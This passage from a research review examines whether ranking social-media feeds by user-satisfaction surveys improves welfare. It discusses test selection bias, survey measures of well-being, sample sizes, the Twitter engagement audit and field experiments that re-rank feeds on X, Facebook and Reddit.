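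Video views also rose more than watch time, so the average time per video fell by about 0.07% in one part of the app and 0.4% in the other. With SAQRec, people apparently watched fewer videos but spent longer on each. Both systems learned from satisfaction questionnaires and lengthened use, but total time alone would not show that they did so in opposite ways.

Some of the evidence favors Li and colleagues. Satisfied answers increased and dissatisfied ones fell, so EASQ is unlikely to have held people's attention with worse videos. Retention also responds slowly, so a small gain in seven days may be the start of a larger one. But a seven-day test can't show that the gains lasted, and this one doesn't show whether users were glad of the extra time. Bakhshi and colleagues tested Meta's return question for twice as long and still don't claim to have shown lasting value.

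### Which tests reach the public

A ranking usually has to pass a one- or two-week test before a company launches it, and companies mostly write papers about systems they have launched. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results that inform a launch decision typically include changes in clicks and the number of items shown. A ranking that satisfied people but reduced watch time in its first week could easily fail the test and never appear in a paper. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos might have failed such a test.

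No published satisfaction system has reduced time spent, but this is weak evidence that satisfaction and time spent always rise together. The published results would look the same if companies abandoned every system where the two didn't.

Selection also exaggerates the size of the gains. Suppose many new rankings each raise stay time by a true 0.1%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If a company launches only those with a statistically significant gain, about one in six will pass, and their measured gains will average 0.25%. The published figures would be two and a half times the true gain, even if every team reported its own test honestly. The exaggeration is smaller in very large tests, but without margins of error for SAQRec or EASQ, readers can't tell how much it affects those results.

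Long tests are also a selected group, because teams usually stop a test early when the effect is very large, especially if it is bad. As a result, there is more evidence about how good effects develop than about how bad ones do. Sigerson and colleagues call for a systematic catalog of how effects change over time, covering ordinary changes as well as major ones. Such a catalog would be most useful for satisfaction rankings if it included the versions that companies tried and dropped.

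## Measuring user welfare

Watch time and return visits measure what people do, and item-level surveys measure what they think of single videos. A platform or an outside researcher can test whether a new ranking leaves people better off by randomly assigning users to the old or new ranking, waiting several weeks or months, and comparing the groups' answers to a user-level survey. The survey can include different kinds of questions, each based on a different idea of what is good for a person.

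| Measure | Example of a question | What it assumes is good for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the platform | How was your experience on YouTube today? | Using a product they approve of |
| Reported experiences | Did anything on Facebook affect you negatively in the last two weeks? | Avoiding harm they notice and having good encounters |
| Regret | Do you wish you had spent the time on something else? | Doing about as well as their best alternative |
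| Willingness to pay | How much money would you need to give up the app for a month? | Having what they would give up money for |
| Well-being scale | How often have you felt cheerful in the past two weeks? | Feeling well in life as a whole |

Some platforms ask about satisfaction with the last session when the user next opens the app, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This misses anyone who was so disappointed that they never came back. A satisfied user may also be worse off, for instance if an app they love regularly keeps them up until two in the morning.

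Some surveys cover only bad experiences. In its TRIPS survey, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such reports can reveal harm that automatic classifiers miss, because a remark that is a joke from a friend may be a threat from a stranger. But users can report only the harm they recognize, so someone who believes a false story won't report it as misinformation.

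*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines regret as the value of the best thing the user could have done minus the value of what the system recommended. Suppose the system recommends a highly rated restaurant across town that gives someone 8 points of enjoyment, minus 5 for travel, when a nearby café would have given them 6, minus 1 for travel. The restaurant leaves them 3 points better off than staying at home, but the café would have left them 5 points better off, so the regret is 2. A recommender could decline to suggest anything with a high expected regret. Uğurel and Yabe tested this only on simulated travelers, because nobody can observe how the evening at the café would have gone, and a person answering a survey about regret would also have to imagine it.

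Economists often measure welfare by the most a person would pay for something, or the least they would accept to give it up. Using real money discourages careless answers, but temptation can raise these amounts just as enjoyment can. A teenager may demand a large sum to leave an app only because all their friends are on it. A related measure is consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Uğurel and Yabe cite a field experiment in which personalized rankings produced a much larger surplus than a bestseller list, though some users gained far more than others.

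Well-being scales contain no questions about the product. Respondents to the WHO-5 index rate how often, over the past two weeks, they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting. This is close to what most people mean by well-being, but sleep, work, health and family also affect the answers, so even a feed that matters to someone may account for very little of their score.

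### What ranking changes have moved

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, such as exchanges between friends. In a test that year, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If that is a relative change, it would raise a share of 20%, for example, to 20.1%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the recent changes and a group that had gone without them for six months.

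Later tests at Facebook were no clearer. Even with large ranking changes and large samples, the results for satisfaction with the feed were insignificant or barely significant. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Narrow outcomes move more easily. One platform at the 2024 workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly affect general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, a change in design rather than ranking, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and well-being didn't change.

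### How many people a test needs

Let d be the effect in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with two groups of equal size:

People needed in each group ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect (standard deviations) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Asking participants the same questions before the test can reduce the required sample size. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts it by about half. Dropout means that more people must be recruited. If 40% of participants answer the final survey, getting 6,300 answers requires nearly 16,000 recruits.

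Facebook's survey of 100,000 people could usually have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations if the two groups were equal in size, or 0.03 if a tenth of the people were in the control group. Few outside researchers can work on that scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report that they spent more than $400,000 to recruit 9,386 people for a six-month experiment, or about $43 each, and "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks". At that price, recruiting the 78,400 people needed to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would cost more than $3 million.

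### What a null result leaves open

An effect too small to detect can still matter on a large platform. If well-being scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 48th. But if 10% of a platform's 100 million users have low enough well-being to need help, the same fall would raise that share to 10.9%, adding 900,000 people.

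Most of these tests also compare one feed with another. If both are equally bad for people, the test will show no difference, just as a trial of two brands of cigarettes might show no difference in lung disease.

An effect may also persist after its cause is removed, so researchers who test only the removal can miss it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, but switching the other way had no detectable effect on opinions.

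The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users who switch it off still see posts from the accounts they follow. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would therefore have wrongly suggested that it had no political effect. Part of the difference between the effects of switching it on and off could have another cause, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

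Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on well-being. The estimated effect was a decrease of 0.033 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from a decrease of about 0.10 to an increase of about 0.04. That range includes effects twice as large as ranking changes usually have, so the result is equally weak evidence that the algorithm is harmless and that it does harm.

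### The Twitter audit

Researchers can detect larger effects by asking people about each post right after they read it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

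For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they rated its political leaning, any hostility toward the author's opponents, and how the tweet changed their feelings about each side. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one.

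| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' anxiety | +0.12 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' sadness | +0.09 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
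| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed made readers feel more of all four emotions. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tested its rankings for whether users came back. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 for tweet authors and 0.37 for readers.

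Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter selected for them, but among political tweets, they preferred the ones they would have seen by simply following accounts. A general distaste for politics can't explain the second result, because it compares political tweets in one feed with political tweets in the other.

These differences are several times larger than the usual effects on well-being, but they describe reactions to single tweets, and anger at a tweet may be gone by the next day. Reading and rating about twenty tweets in a row also differs from scrolling. Participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics, and the results were similar.

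### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it. They kept the top ten of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

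The reduction in hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican tweets insulting Democrats but about as many Democratic tweets insulting Republicans. Satisfaction alignment could therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing people more of what they already agree with. However, readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from those after Twitter's own ranking.

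This risk may depend on the ranking rule and the pool of posts. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would gladly read.

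The improvement in mood is probably larger than a platform could achieve. Each person said in one sitting which tweets they wanted and which made them happy, so a general liking for a tweet could affect both answers. The third feed also used real answers for every tweet, whereas a platform has to predict them. One platform told the 2024 workshop that predictions correlate with answers at 0.2. At that correlation, the improvement would be about a fifth as large, assuming predictions affect mood only through what people want.

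Predicted answers can still change a live feed noticeably. In 2020, Facebook's "worth your time" predictions cut views of misinformation by 12%, but that figure doesn't measure how people felt or what they believed afterwards.

### X since the audit

The audit took place a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed its data after matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the engagement-based feeds of 179. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk replied to them or retweeted them. Some of what the audit measured may therefore reflect Musk's prominence as well as ranking by engagement.

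Twitter's ranking has changed considerably since the audit. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Social Media Today reports that Musk has said the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. According to *x-algorithm*, xAI's description of the 2026 code, a model based on the Grok language model predicts what each user will do with a post, and the score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement. The audit's effect sizes may therefore not hold for the current feed, and checking them would require repeating the audit.

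### Field experiments on altered feeds

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a different ranking, because a browser extension can reorder posts before they reach the user's screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used this method on X with 1,256 people for ten days. The extension raised or lowered the number of posts they saw that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Seeing more also made people sadder and angrier straight away. Rates of reposting and liking didn't change significantly.

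Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers:

- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
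- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. Polarization here means the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party.

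| Ranking | Polarization | Experience on the platforms | Well-being (WHO-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

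The overall result for well-being has a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03. This fairly precise null result makes a large effect of these rankings unlikely, at least at the amount of exposure people received. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so someone who did half their scrolling on a phone got about half the treatment. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although people with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the others.

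The rankings made the platforms slightly worse to use. The experience index combines questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being affected negatively and seeing content that is bad for the world, so a lower score could mean fewer good experiences or more bad ones. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experience may have worsened because the team hadn't tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". "Add News" reduced polarization the most but had the worst effect on experience, so a platform that chose among these rankings by user satisfaction would probably reject it.

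Time spent on the platforms didn't change consistently with either measure. Across the five rankings combined, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. None of these experiments ranked posts by predicted survey answers, so they show how much an altered feed can change welfare measures, but not whether aligning the feed with users' stated satisfaction would change them.

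### Harms that averages hide

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, knowledge of the news changed by only −0.024 standard deviations overall. It fell by 0.147 among participants who weren't Democrats and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.047 among Democrats. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some differences would appear by chance, but the gap between these two is nearly four times its standard error.

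Platforms disagree about how often ranking changes affect groups of users differently. At the 2024 workshop, several said they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users. Others said that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on everyone. Even then, the absolute effects can differ greatly. A 10% cut in misinformation removes ten posts a month for someone who sees 100 a month, but one every ten months for someone who sees one a month.

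The people at greatest risk may be too few to noticeably change an average. Suppose a new ranking lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take 157,000 people in each group. If the researchers knew who the 2% were and surveyed only them, 63 people in each group would be enough.

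Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be fine for most viewers but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. A satisfaction model might not protect that person, because they may sincerely rate each video highly and the model learns mostly from the answers of people whom such videos don't hurt. One remedy is to set a goal for the worst-affected users instead of the average user. Researchers described a change to YouTube's recommender in 2021 that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

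### Harms to people outside the survey

User satisfaction surveys may not measure harm to other people. A viewer may enjoy a video that humiliates a classmate, but only the viewer answers the survey, and the classmate may not even use the app. Someone may also enjoy a false story about vaccines and then persuade a relative not to get vaccinated. In the Twitter audit, ranking by what readers wanted reduced attacks on their own side but not attacks on their opponents, as one would expect if people object mainly to hostility aimed at themselves.

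A platform can ask users to consider others, as Facebook did when it asked whether posts were good for the world. An internal analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be rated bad for the world and less likely to be rated good for it. But these answers are viewers' guesses about other people's welfare, and viewers may guess badly about people they dislike.

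Ordinary experiments miss many of these effects because they change the feed for only some viewers, who still share friends and publishers with everyone else. If a kinder feed led one person to post fewer insults, that person's friends in both groups would benefit, so the difference between the groups would understate the gain. Publishers are also unlikely to change what they write for a ranking that only a few thousand people see. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a whole platform adopted their rankings, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. They might also learn to write posts that merely look constructive to a classifier. To find out, a platform would have to change the feed for entire communities and compare them with others. A test across 50 cities would have only 50 independent units, even if millions of people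 lived in them.
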